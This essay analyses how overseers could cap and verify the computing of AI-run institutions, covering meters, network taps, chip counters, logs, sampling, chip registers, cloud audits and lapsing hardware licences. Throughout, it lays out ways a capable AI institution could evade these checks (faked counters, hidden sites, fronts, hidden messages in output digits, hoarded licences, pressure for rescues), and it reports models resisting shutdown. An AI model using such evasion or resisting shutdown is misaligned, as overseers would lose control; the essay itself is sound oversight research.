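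A more basic limit for AI-run institutions is that these experiments distinguish training from inference, but not one kind of inference from another. An agency allowed to run agents all day could have them read private letters, and this would probably look much like its declared work. Only the total amount of computation would help detect it, and only if the extra reading took more than the agency could explain.

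Detailed recordings can also reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier studies in which researchers recovered a model's design and parameters from physical traces, and reconstructed users' text from which parts of a model were active. A security agency would have good reason to object if inspectors removed such recordings from the site. The inspectors could instead analyse them there and take away only the result.

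### Network taps

Chips that work on a job together send each other data over cables. A device called a network tap copies a random sample of this traffic. Inspectors can calculate what the declared work should have sent and compare it with the sample. The comparison could confirm that the declared work took place and expose undeclared work.

A tap reveals more than any other instrument outside the chip, since the traffic can include a model's inner calculations and the text it is working on. Inspectors worry that the institution has tampered with the tap, while the institution worries that it is a tool for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose devices that have no internet connection and use simple, public designs that both sides have examined. Each side could also take apart a random sample of the devices.

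The analysis would take place in a "trusted cluster". The inspectors supply and run the computers, so they can trust the results. The institution controls the room, checks people as they leave, and may shield the walls against radio signals, so that only a verdict gets out.

Nobody has deployed such a system. Designing suitable taps, or finding existing ones, is still an open problem, and the strongest versions would require new hardware next to the chips. Taps between servers would be easier to fit than taps between single chips, but a small model can run entirely inside one server, in which case the traffic outside would be little more than questions and answers. If overseers had divided the site into groups of 128 chips with slow links between them, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, they would have fewer and slower cables to watch but could learn less from them.

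### Counters and records inside the chip

AI chips already have built-in counters that track their operation. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine that Nvidia has included in its GPUs for several generations, including counters for power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Software can read them once a second without slowing the chip or accessing the user's code or data. This is the cheapest method because the instruments are already in place.

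The method can also be accurate. Gargiulo and Kulp report that it averaged 98.2% across twenty families of disguise, but only 42.6% against the hardest. The decisive weakness, which a better detector would not fix, is that the operator's own software reads the counters. A dishonest operator could make up the numbers, or replay those from a permitted job while running a forbidden one.

Chips could instead produce records that the operator cannot alter. A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which could sign a certificate for each job stating the code, data and model used. Baker and colleagues think this would give inspectors a fuller view than any other method and, in the long run, perhaps the smallest errors.

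But today's chips are probably not secure enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official rating, and in 2024 Intel counted 55 flaws in its own and AMD's comparable products. Nobody can repair a flaw in the silicon after the chip leaves the factory, and replacing 7,100 H100s at $30,000 each would cost over $200 million. Inspectors would also have to trust the manufacturer. The features that measure a chip's use could also be used for enforcement, by making the chip stop working without a valid licence.

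### Operators' logs

Logs contain the most information, but the party under suspicion produces them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing between uses and let outside auditors check the reports. An auditor would have to confirm that the disclosed computing is divided as claimed and that the company has no undisclosed computing. Logs can help only with the first task, so auditors would still need to count chips and read meters.

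Dean and Larsen describe the procedure for companies. Each job gets an entry listing its owner, chip type, time and chip-hours used. For inference, the entry also includes the model and the number of tokens. If an agent started the job, the entry names that agent and lists any further jobs and agents the job started. An AI-run institution would need this last rule more than any company, because without it nobody could trace a chain of agents back to an approved task.

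The company then converts all its chips to a common unit, sorts the jobs into categories and estimates the idle time. It might publish the result every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects.

Dean and Larsen concede that this basic procedure would not withstand a company trying to cheat, but they argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. The 6% in the table is therefore a forecast for a system that doesn't exist yet, not the measured accuracy of an instrument.

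Their confidence rests partly on human motives. If a false report carries legal liability, a chief executive and board will want to check reports before publishing them. An AI-run institution would therefore need a human signatory for its reports, as it would for its spending.

The institution would be easier to audit than a company in one respect, because a cap on total computation doesn't require anyone to separate research from other work.

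### Re-running a sample

Inspectors can check whether declared work took place by repeating some of it. The institution saves a record of each job, including the model, the input and the output. The inspectors choose records at random and rerun those jobs on computers they trust. For a training run, they would start from a saved copy of the partly trained model and check whether continuing the training produces the next saved copy.

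A small sample goes a long way. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 6% of the records are false, 50 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If 1% are false, the same chance requires 300 checks. If each record is a 10,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion parameters, 300 checks take about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 25 minutes on one H100 at 40% of its rated speed. The number of checks does not depend on how many records the institution has.

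The check has to allow for harmless differences. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking training records, points out that a stricter test catches more cheats but also rejects more honest work. If an honest record failed one time in a thousand, an honest institution would have a 26% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks.

This trade-off may be avoidable for inference. Chips round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order changes the last digits. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that these differences are almost entirely predictable, although many engineers treat them as random noise. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when they used the same type of chip, software, number format and batch size (how many requests the chip handles together). The exceptions were some compressed models whose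 software adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

Most of these conditions stay fixed while a system is running. The batch size changes constantly, but recording it takes only one extra number per step. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact results of four types of Nvidia chip, so inspectors wouldn't need the same hardware as the institution. So far it has reproduced one full pass through a small model with four billion parameters.

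If inspectors accept approximate matches, an institution can hide messages in the last digits or add undeclared requests to a batch. Requiring an exact match prevents the hidden messages and usually exposes the extra requests, because they usually change the digits. In some of the tests, however, especially with prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, a larger batch gave identical results, so an exact comparison would not have detected the added requests.

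Re-running a job can confirm that its answer is correct, but not that the institution used as much computation as it claimed. An institution could inflate its claim to hide other work. It could report the same job twice, declare a program full of calculations that have no effect and then skip them, or declare a large model whose answers a much smaller one can predict. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicates, examining the code and requiring the intermediate results to match as well. They expect the useless calculations to be the hardest to find.

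### When the institution is more capable than its inspectors

Three of the six methods that Baker and colleagues recommend depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence services. These are the methods that governments could use soonest. They would be much weaker against an AI-run institution, because there may be no human employee who knows what its agents are doing. A technician could still report an unlisted rack or a disconnected meter.

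That makes the technical instruments more important, but a clever enough disguise could defeat some of them. Human researchers invented every disguise in the experiments on current and power. A more capable AI system might find one that none of them thought of, and practise it on its own chips before the inspectors arrived. Examining code is even more vulnerable to disguise, since the institution writes the code. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI model could examine it, but overseers would then have to trust that model's judgment.

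Even an estimate of the best achievable utilisation can be too low if the institution has better engineers than the inspectors realise. If inspectors believe that nobody can get more than 40% utilisation out of a chip, and the institution has secretly reached 60%, it can use a third of its chip-hours for undeclared work while its declared work still appears to account for all of them.

Chip counts and electricity metering are the checks least vulnerable to a clever institution. Intelligence alone can't make energy disappear between two meters. To defeat these checks, the institution would have to lay an unmetered cable, replace a meter or win over an inspector. It would need help with the physical work, and anyone it hired could tell others about it.

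Random sampling is also hard to cheat, as long as the institution hands over its records before the inspectors draw the sample. No institution, however capable, can predict a fair draw, so it could gain only by inflating the records or interfering with the draw.

Overseers can make these simple checks sufficient by limiting the number of chips at a site. If the cap is 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year in 16-bit operations, about 1,430 H100s could not exceed it even if they ran at their full rated speed all year. If the site has no more chips than that, inspectors only need to count them and make sure that no others arrive. They don't need to know how efficiently the chips run or what they compute. However, at 40% utilisation the institution can use only two-fifths of its allowance. Overseers could allow it more chips if it accepted sensors, taps and sampling, but they would then be relying on the instruments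 that a clever institution has the best chance of fooling.

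## Resources outside the declared sites

Inspectors could account for every chip-hour at an institution's declared sites and still not know whether it has computing elsewhere. Sensors at known sites test only what Parshall, borrowing terms from arms control, calls correctness, meaning that the known chips do what their owner declared. They do not test completeness, meaning that there are no other chips.

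An AI-run institution could get computing power outside its declared sites in four ways: building a facility without declaring it, renting chips from a cloud company, having contractors or allies do the work, or using other people's computers without permission. Satellites and power meters can help find an undeclared facility, but they are of little use for detecting rented chips, which sit openly in commercial data centres.

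### What counts as the institution's own

A cap has to define whose consumption it covers, and company accounting offers a starting point. A parent company must include in its consolidated accounts every company it controls, even if it doesn't own all the shares. Under international accounting standards, the parent has control if it can direct the other company's main activities, gains or loses depending on how that company performs, and can use its power to affect those gains or losses. Without this rule, a company could hide its debts by moving them to a subsidiary.

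The equivalent rule for computing would count any chip whose work the institution directs and benefits from, whoever owns it.

| Outside computing | Who directs the chips? | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared facility | The institution | Yes |
| Rented chips | The institution, during the rental | Yes, for the hours rented |
| Contractor following the institution's orders | The institution, through the contractor | Yes |
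| Supplier selling finished work | The supplier | No |
| Ally sharing its results | The ally | No |
| Computers used without permission | The institution, in fact though not in law | Yes |

If the institution buys 10,000 intelligence reports from a company that decides for itself how to produce them, the company controls the chips, so the purchase would appear in the institution's financial accounts but not in its compute accounts. Overseers could close this gap by requiring suppliers to report how much computing each order took and counting it towards the cap. If an ally runs its own models and gives the institution the conclusions for free, there is no invoice. To prevent this, the law would have to forbid the institution to accept such help, much as the Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to accept most unpaid work.

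The rule also has to cover control without any legal right, because in July 2026 AI agents used computers that nobody had granted them.

Control is harder to establish when it is unclear where one AI system ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household that asks an AI agent to speed up its internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out cheap open-source agents that exchange data with an outside mapping service. Three months later, the FBI discovers that the household has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and it is hard even to say how many AI systems took part.

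Arbel and colleagues would group AI systems by their goals, and they illustrate why with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are happy as long as either one succeeds, Anna may confess to Betty's crimes and transfer her own property to Betty before a court can seize it. Similarly, an uncapped copy of a capped institution's model could pursue the institution's goals on someone else's chips without orders or payment, so a rule that counts only what the institution controls would not include the copy.

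In an experiment by Palisade Research, which Arbel and colleagues describe, models that already resisted being shut down did so more often when their instructions said the computer held their only copy. This suggests that some models behave differently if copies of them survive elsewhere, although the wording may simply have drawn attention to the shutdown.

Overseers wanted a cap because they cannot observe a system's goals. It would be easier to control where the institution's models are. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's parameters inside a data centre, and then monitoring that data centre closely.

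### Registers of chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Covert sites may be hard to find, and several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together over a network. New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. A register could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to the site that uses it, and the law could forbid transfers to unregistered sites.

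A register can track a single chip as well as it can track 10,000, but it does not cover chips sold before it began. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Those 3.4 million chips would fill more than 470 sites the size of the 10-megawatt example. Epoch AI identified the facilities that house only 15% of the total, but it used public sources and looked only for large facilities, so a government that could demand sales records would probably find more.

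Dishonest owners can also forge the records behind a register. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines how the United States could check that exported chips stay where they should. Some buyers deal directly with Nvidia, but others go through distributors and a large network of small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of checking shipping documents as low and that of in-person inspections as high.

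Even an inspection can fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, of servers they had already shipped. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to get the names of the company's representatives in advance, check their credentials on arrival, and make sure the machines run.

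Another proposal is to ask owners to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. An institution that had moved one of those chips to a secret site would have to retrieve it quickly.

Another method tests a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the distance *d* between them must satisfy

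*d* ≤ *ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within one millisecond places the chip no more than 150 kilometres away. This works only if each chip has a secret key that proves its identity. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place.

A register for an AI-run institution would have to record who uses each chip as well as where it is. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, any unmonitored cluster of more than 16 H100s would be a violation, so inspectors would only have to find it. But if the law capped a single institution, most data centres would be legal, and inspectors would also have to show that the institution was using the one they had found.

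### Audits of cloud companies

Cloud companies know who their customers are, or at least who pays. Avellar and Grunewald propose that they use their records to calculate how much computation each large customer has received:

FLOP = peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

If the institution rented 1,000 H100s for 30 days and they averaged 40% of their rated speed, the result would be

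10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 2.6 million s × 1,000 ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is the most that the draft treaty would allow in one training run.

The company's own records show the number of chips, their type and the rental time. Utilisation is harder to determine, and a company that can't measure it may estimate it from power use or assume a standard figure. In this example, assuming 20% would understate the computation by half. Overseers could avoid the problem by counting every rented chip against the cap at its full rated speed.

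The company would then check its totals against the chip-hours it had billed and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald designed these audits for export controls and expect them to be moderately effective, but export inspectors do not yet use them. Two reports a year would also be too few to stop an institution from exceeding an annual cap, since it could use up its allowance in the first month.

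Avellar and Grunewald would audit only customers above some threshold, which they do not specify. Suppose it were 100,000 chip-hours a quarter. The rental in the example is 720,000 chip-hours, but if the institution split it equally among ten cloud companies, each would record 72,000 and none would report it. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

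An institution could also rent computing through front companies. Cloud companies could look for fronts by checking who owns and directs each customer and whether its line of business explains how much computing it rents. But Avellar and Grunewald concede that a sophisticated customer could set up or buy a front with a plausible business. The institution would still have to pay for the computing, so auditors might detect it from payments in the institution's bank records.

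### Satellites and the power grid

Satellites can spot large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. The example site is right at that limit. An undeclared 9-megawatt site might escape notice, and it could hold about 6,400 H100s, enough to nearly double the institution's computing.

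Parshall investigated whether data from the power grid could reveal much smaller sites. The smallest had 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, it would draw about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American homes. Such a load would be obvious on a household meter, so the site would need a commercial or industrial one.

An undeclared AI site in a commercial building would be easier to detect by the pattern of its load than by its size. About 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts, but most businesses close at night, so their average load is about half their peak, whereas an AI site runs around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six typically had a monthly average above 90% of the peak. An operator could imitate a normal business by computing only in the daytime, but would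 then need twice as many chips for the same work.

Power companies have found hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 sites were operating at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, located the theft by comparing the power flowing into local lines with the power recorded by meters further along them. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80%, but overseers of a cap would need to find more than four sites out of five.

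A hidden site is harder to find if it shares a meter with a larger business. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the site, which means at least about 130 kilowatts to hide 16 chips. The grid data would not reveal the site directly, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. In many of Parshall's scenarios, this would take roughly 30,000 visits, about as many as America's workplace safety agency makes in a year. Larger sites have fewer possible hosts. Parshall calculates that 20,000 H100s would draw 32 megawatts. Only about fifty American industrial sites, such as refineries and steel mills, are large enough to conceal them, so inspectors could visit them all.

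These results depend on conditions that might not hold for a cap on one institution. Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own electricity, and does not count data centres as possible hosts because a treaty would require their owners to declare them. Without such a treaty, a commercial data centre would be an excellent host because it uses power day and night and regularly receives new servers.

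The whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies that Baker and colleagues recommend could also help to find hidden sites with thousands of chips.

| Check | Size at which it is likely to find a hidden site |
|---|---|
| Chip register | Any size for new chips, but not for chips sold earlier |
| Cloud audit | Depends on the reporting threshold |
| Satellites | Above 10 megawatts |
| Grid data, site with its own meter | 26 kilowatts, or 16 H100s |
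| Grid data, site behind a host's meter | No fixed size: inspectors must visit hosts |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Thousands of chips used for months |

### If strong models need less computation

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which started an argument about how large a hidden site would have to be to be dangerous. According to the commenter backslashN, *AI 2040: Plan A*, AI Futures Project's proposal for an international effort to control the pace of AI development, assumes that developers can safely publish new algorithms because inspectors will be watching every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN argued that if a small cluster is enough, publication would help a covert project. Another commenter concluded that a pause in AI development could not last as long as AI Futures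 Project had expected.

Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities need, since Anthropic's strongest models may have needed more than most. He gave an example with guessed figures. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and newer methods have cut the requirement threefold, a developer would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, and more to match its successors.

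The example site's speed and power figures show how large a hidden site would have to be to finish such a training run in two years.

| Training run | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 40,000 | 56 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,000 | 5.6 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, after algorithms improve sixfold | 660 | 0.9 megawatts |

(Parshall's 20,000 H100s would finish the largest of these runs in two years, but only at about twice the average speed assumed here.)

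Satellites would probably find the 56-megawatt site, but might well miss one of 5.6 megawatts. This weakens Nesov's reply, because the model in his example already needs too little computation for satellites to be reliable. His reply would better defend plans that rely on watching large clusters if the dangerous capabilities took closer to 10²⁷ FLOP. A covert project would also need skilled engineers, data and computing for experiments, and after two years its methods might be out of date.

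An AI-run institution that already has a capable model could skip training and run a copy at the hidden site. Under the assumptions used for the 10-megawatt site, 16 H100s could run about 640 agents at 50 tokens a second each. The agents could work separately, so small sites would not need fast connections to one another.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computation needed for a violation falls, searches for hidden sites fail before the other checks do. Inspectors could still monitor known sites and track new chips. A secret chip factory might eventually become feasible too, but it would be larger and easier to find than the sites it supplied. This is a strong reason to start a chip register early, because inspectors may have to search for any chip sold before it begins.

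### Proving an absence

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the places where the ground had shaken. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that neither came from a technical expert.

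Neither three nor seven inspections a year could have proved that no tests were taking place. If 100 tremors a year had been ambiguous and one of them had been a test, seven random inspections would have had a 7% chance of finding it, and three would have had a 3% chance. Inspectors who chose the most suspicious tremors would have done better, but finding nothing would still have left doubt.

The same reasoning applies to hidden computing. Let *q* be the probability, before a search, that a hidden site exists, and let *d* be the probability that the search would find it. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the site exists falls to

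*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*).

Suppose that overseers think there is a 20% chance that an institution has an undeclared site, and a search finds nothing. If the search had a 90% chance of finding such a site, the probability that one exists falls to about 2%. If the search had only a 10% chance, as might be true of a few racks in someone else's data centre, the probability falls to 18%.

An institution could try to lower the chance of discovery by dividing its hidden computing among many small sites. But each extra site is also another one that inspectors might find. If there are *k* hidden sites and inspectors visit a random fraction *p* of the possible hosts, the chance that they find at least one is

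1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site, inspectors would have to visit 95% of the hosts if there were one such site, 26% if there were ten, and 3% if there were a hundred.

More inspections would also reveal more secrets. In 1963, inspections offered opportunities for espionage as well as reassurance. Daley cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the access needed to show compliance can expose weaknesses to an enemy. He adds that better AI analysis could make this worse, since it would detect more violations but also infer more secrets from the same records. Domestic opponents of an agreement could then use any remaining doubt to demand more access. An enemy could also steal what inspectors learned about a security agency, even though the agency's overseers are not its enemies.

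The treaty that the two countries signed later in 1963 did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections. The draft treaty's exemption for clusters of up to 16 H100s is a similar compromise. The exemption makes sense for limits on training, but an AI-run institution with a finished model could run hundreds of agents on each exempt cluster. Overseers could instead forbid the institution to use any undeclared chips. Inspectors might still miss a small site, but if they found one, they would not have to prove that it was large enough to matter.

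## What happens when the cap is reached

Suppose inspectors have found every chip, and an AI-run institution uses up its computing allowance for the year by the end of September. If the cap is only a rule, the institution can keep computing in October, and inspectors will find and report the excess later. The chips will stop on 1 October if the cap is physically enforced, because they will have no electricity or no valid permission to run.

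*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly distinguishes verification from enforcement for AI chips. Verification can show that somebody broke a rule, but it relies on the threat of punishment to deter violations, whereas enforcement on the chip prevents them. The Antideficiency Act also relies on the threat of punishment, since an official can still sign a contract that the agency cannot afford.

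Whether a physical cap leads to a confrontation depends on what it limits. An institution with a fixed number of chips can run them all year, and new work waits when they are all busy. If the cap is on the year's total operations or energy, the institution can use up its allowance, and then everything stops at once. Overseers who want to avoid a sudden stop have a reason to limit chips or megawatts instead. But chips do not expire, so overseers who also want the power to stop the institution need to control something that runs out.

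### Permission that lapses

Electricity is the simplest thing to cut off, if outsiders control the supply and the institution has no generator. Engineers have also designed chips that need permission to run. These would stop when permission was withheld, even if the overseers did not know where the chips were.

An order to stop would be unreliable, because the chip's owner could block the signal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that lapses unless somebody renews it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out how this could work:

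1. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends the number to the overseers.
2. If the overseers agree to more computing, they use a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops.

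The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. In Petrie's design, thousands of small blocks on each chip carry out these steps separately, and each block controls an essential function, such as addition. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

An earlier design would need only new firmware, the basic software built into a chip. The example licence in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the steps that pace a chip's work. An H100 runs roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last about a week. To limit the 10-megawatt site to half a year's running time, overseers would issue about 27 licences for each chip, or 190,000 in all. This caps chip-hours rather than operations,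 because a cycle counts the same however much work the chip does in it.

An institution could save up licences and use them after its overseers had refused to issue more. Petrie suggests that, before issuing new licences, regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old ones. Giving each licence an expiry date as well as an amount would also help, though the chip would then need a clock that its owner could not reset.

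Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a second processor to guard each AI chip. The guard would share a sealed enclosure with the chip and handle everything that passed between the chip and the outside world, so it could count operations and block any that exceeded the limit. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the guard would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. For an annual cap, each guard could hold its own chip to a share of the total. A cap on one training run is harder to enforce because thousands of chips contribute to the same result. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that the guards exchange running totals for every chip to avoid missing operations or counting them twice.

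When a chip's licence expires, the chip can either shut down or run at reduced capacity, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which compares the licence to a temporary password. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) prefer slowing a chip to stopping it, because a full shutdown also halts harmless work and creates a single point of failure. They designed circuits that restrict a chip's access to its memory. In simulations of an A100, cutting one resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%. The effect depended on the task. Delays in the chip's cache, a small fast memory, slowed the writing of answers by 80% but barely affected the reading of prompts, while shrinking the cache mainly slowed the reading of prompts.

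Slowing the chips could make an allowance last longer. If the institution had used 90% of its allowance by the end of September, the remaining 10% would last one month at the chips' usual speed, or until the end of the year at a third of that speed.

### Who signs

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme point out in *Resourced Authority* (2026) that whoever holds the signing key is the real governing authority. A single official who held it could switch off a country's defences, and a thief who copied it could license chips indefinitely. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest that a licence could require signatures from all or most of a group of governments.

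How often renewal fails depends heavily on how many signatures it requires. Suppose there are five signatories, each with an independent 5% chance of being unreachable on a given day. If all five must sign, renewal fails on 23% of days. If any three are enough, it fails on about 0.1% of days, but the institution needs to deceive or win over only three people to obtain more computing. Requiring all five also lets any one of them shut the institution down.

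Baker and colleagues advise that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. This protection is weaker when licences lapse automatically, because a few signatories can then cause a shutdown by doing nothing.

The length of a licence involves a similar compromise. If licences last three months, overseers who refuse to renew one may wait three months for the refusal to take effect. If licences last a day, a damaged cable could stop the institution almost as quickly as a deliberate refusal. Petrie suggests licences that last several days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backups.

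### Working systems and designs

Overseers can already impose a physical cap on rented computing, because cloud companies routinely suspend accounts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* surveyed the other methods in April 2026 and found that off-switches inside chips still needed research and development, and that no prototype existed of a system requiring several parties to sign before a training run could start. The nearest commercial product was Intel On Demand, which uses licences to unlock processor features. A similar proposal for AI chips would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expired.

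In 2024, Petrie thought the firmware version could be ready within a year, but warned that physical attacks might defeat it. An early prototype of the guard processor takes detailed measurements of power use. Petrie and Aarne expected a full version of the processor to take two to four years if engineers could easily fit it to existing machines, and longer if chip designers had to build it in.

### Government shutdowns

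American agencies already face an automatic cut-off. The Congressional Research Service explains that if Congress has not provided new money by the start of the fiscal year, agencies follow shutdown procedures that they and the Office of Management and Budget have prepared. They send many of their staff home, but the Antideficiency Act lets work continue in emergencies involving the safety of human life or the protection of property.

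In 1981 Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti interpreted this exception to cover work reasonably connected with safety, if delaying the work would put life or property at significant risk. Congress worried that agencies might read his opinion too broadly, so in 1990 it excluded regular government functions unless suspending them would "imminently threaten" life or property. Even so, about 85% of the Department of Homeland Security's staff kept working during the shutdown of October 2013, some of them because fees or earlier appropriations covered their work. NASA sent about 97% of its staff home.

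An exception for essential work could make a cap on a security institution almost meaningless. Suppose the institution reaches its annual limit after nine months, and 85% of its work counts as essential. If the essential work continues, the institution does 11.55 months' worth of computing that year, so the cap reduces its computing by less than 4% instead of 25%. If the institution foresees this, it can do its optional work first, so that only essential work remains when it reaches the limit and the cap has no effect.

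Agencies also decide which of their own staff are essential, under guidance from OMB. If an AI-run institution decided which of its own work was essential, its overseers could not follow its reasoning.

Physical caps have an advantage over budget caps because chips cannot run without power or a licence, whereas government employees can work through a shutdown on the promise of later pay. Unless overseers build an exception into the system, the institution cannot exempt itself by calling its work essential. It can still ask them for a new licence, and they may find it very hard to refuse.

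### The soft budget constraint

János Kornai, a Hungarian economist, studied why state-owned firms in socialist economies could keep spending more than they earned. He introduced the idea of a soft budget constraint in *Economics of Shortage* (1980) and developed it in a 1986 article, *The Soft Budget Constraint*. A firm has a hard budget constraint if persistent losses eventually force it to cut back or close. The constraint is soft if someone else, usually the state, covers the losses and the managers count on this when they plan. Their expectation matters because an unforeseen rescue does not explain why a firm overspent.

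Kornai listed several ways a state could soften a firm's budget, and each has a counterpart in computing, though only the first would look like raising the cap. The state could pay a subsidy, as overseers could grant extra licences. It could reduce the firm's taxes, as overseers could exempt some work from the count. It could offer easy credit, as overseers could let an institution use part of next year's allowance early without ever deducting it. It could also let the firm charge higher prices, as overseers could change the rate at which they convert different chips into a common unit.

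Suppose an AI-run agency defends hospitals and power stations against cyberattacks, with a cap of 100 units of computing a year. Defence needs 80 units, spread evenly over the year, which leaves 20 for research. The agency uses 40 for research instead, leaving 60 for defence, which run out at the end of September. The overseers can grant another 20 units or leave the hospitals and power stations undefended for three months. If they value the harm from three months without defence at 200 and the harm from exceeding the cap at 20, they will grant the units, and the agency will use 120 units that year.

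Whether overspending is worthwhile for the agency depends on *p*, the probability that it expects a rescue. If a rescue gains it research worth 20, and a refusal would cost it the equivalent of 60, it overspends when

20*p* > 60(1 − *p*),

that is, when *p* is above 75%. An agency that protects hospitals could reasonably expect that. It needn't have bad intentions either, since it might sincerely believe that its research would save lives.

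The overseers could announce in January that they would refuse any request for more computing. By October, however, refusing would harm the public more than giving in, and the agency could predict this. Stiff recounts that American agencies used the same tactic with money before the Antideficiency Act. Releasing the computing in monthly instalments would reveal the shortage earlier, but the agency could still neglect its defence work every month.

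Under the hardware licensing system in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), users whose chips have exhausted their budget must request a new licence, which the authorities can approve or deny in light of current risks. High risk may be a reason to deny the licence, but it is also a security agency's best argument for getting one, so licensing does not reliably hold such an agency to its cap.

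### Making a refusal credible

Overseers can refuse an increase only if the public can manage without whatever they withhold. They could keep part of the allowance in reserve. If they would tolerate at most 100 units, they could give the agency 85 and let an outside panel control the other 15. The reserve has to come out of the 100, because adding it on top would raise the cap. But if the panel approves every request, the agency will plan to spend all 100. The panel would also depend partly on the agency for information about an emergency, and during a fast attack even an hour's deliberation could be harmful. Overseers could deduct whatever the panel released from the following year's allowance, though they would then have to resist the same pressure a year later.

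Rival providers would make each institution easier to replace. If *n* institutions share the work equally and the others must be able to take over when one stops, each needs enough computing for 1/(*n* − 1) of the whole job. Two institutions would together need twice as much computing as one, and five would need 1.25 times as much as one. This spare capacity is dangerous because the institutions could use it for something else. Handing over the work would also take time, and institutions running the same model might all demand more at once.

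Rehearsals could show overseers whether they can refuse to raise the cap without serious harm. They might let the licences on 1% of the chips lapse each week (71 chips at the 10-megawatt site). This would test the switch with little disruption, but to learn whether hospitals could cope without the agency, overseers would have to stop the whole site, perhaps for a night. If the agency kept working normally, it would probably have undeclared computing. A real attack might come during the rehearsal, and announcing the date would give enemies time to prepare. It would also let the agency postpone difficult work to make the cut-off look harmless. A surprise rehearsal would be a better test but would put more people at risk.

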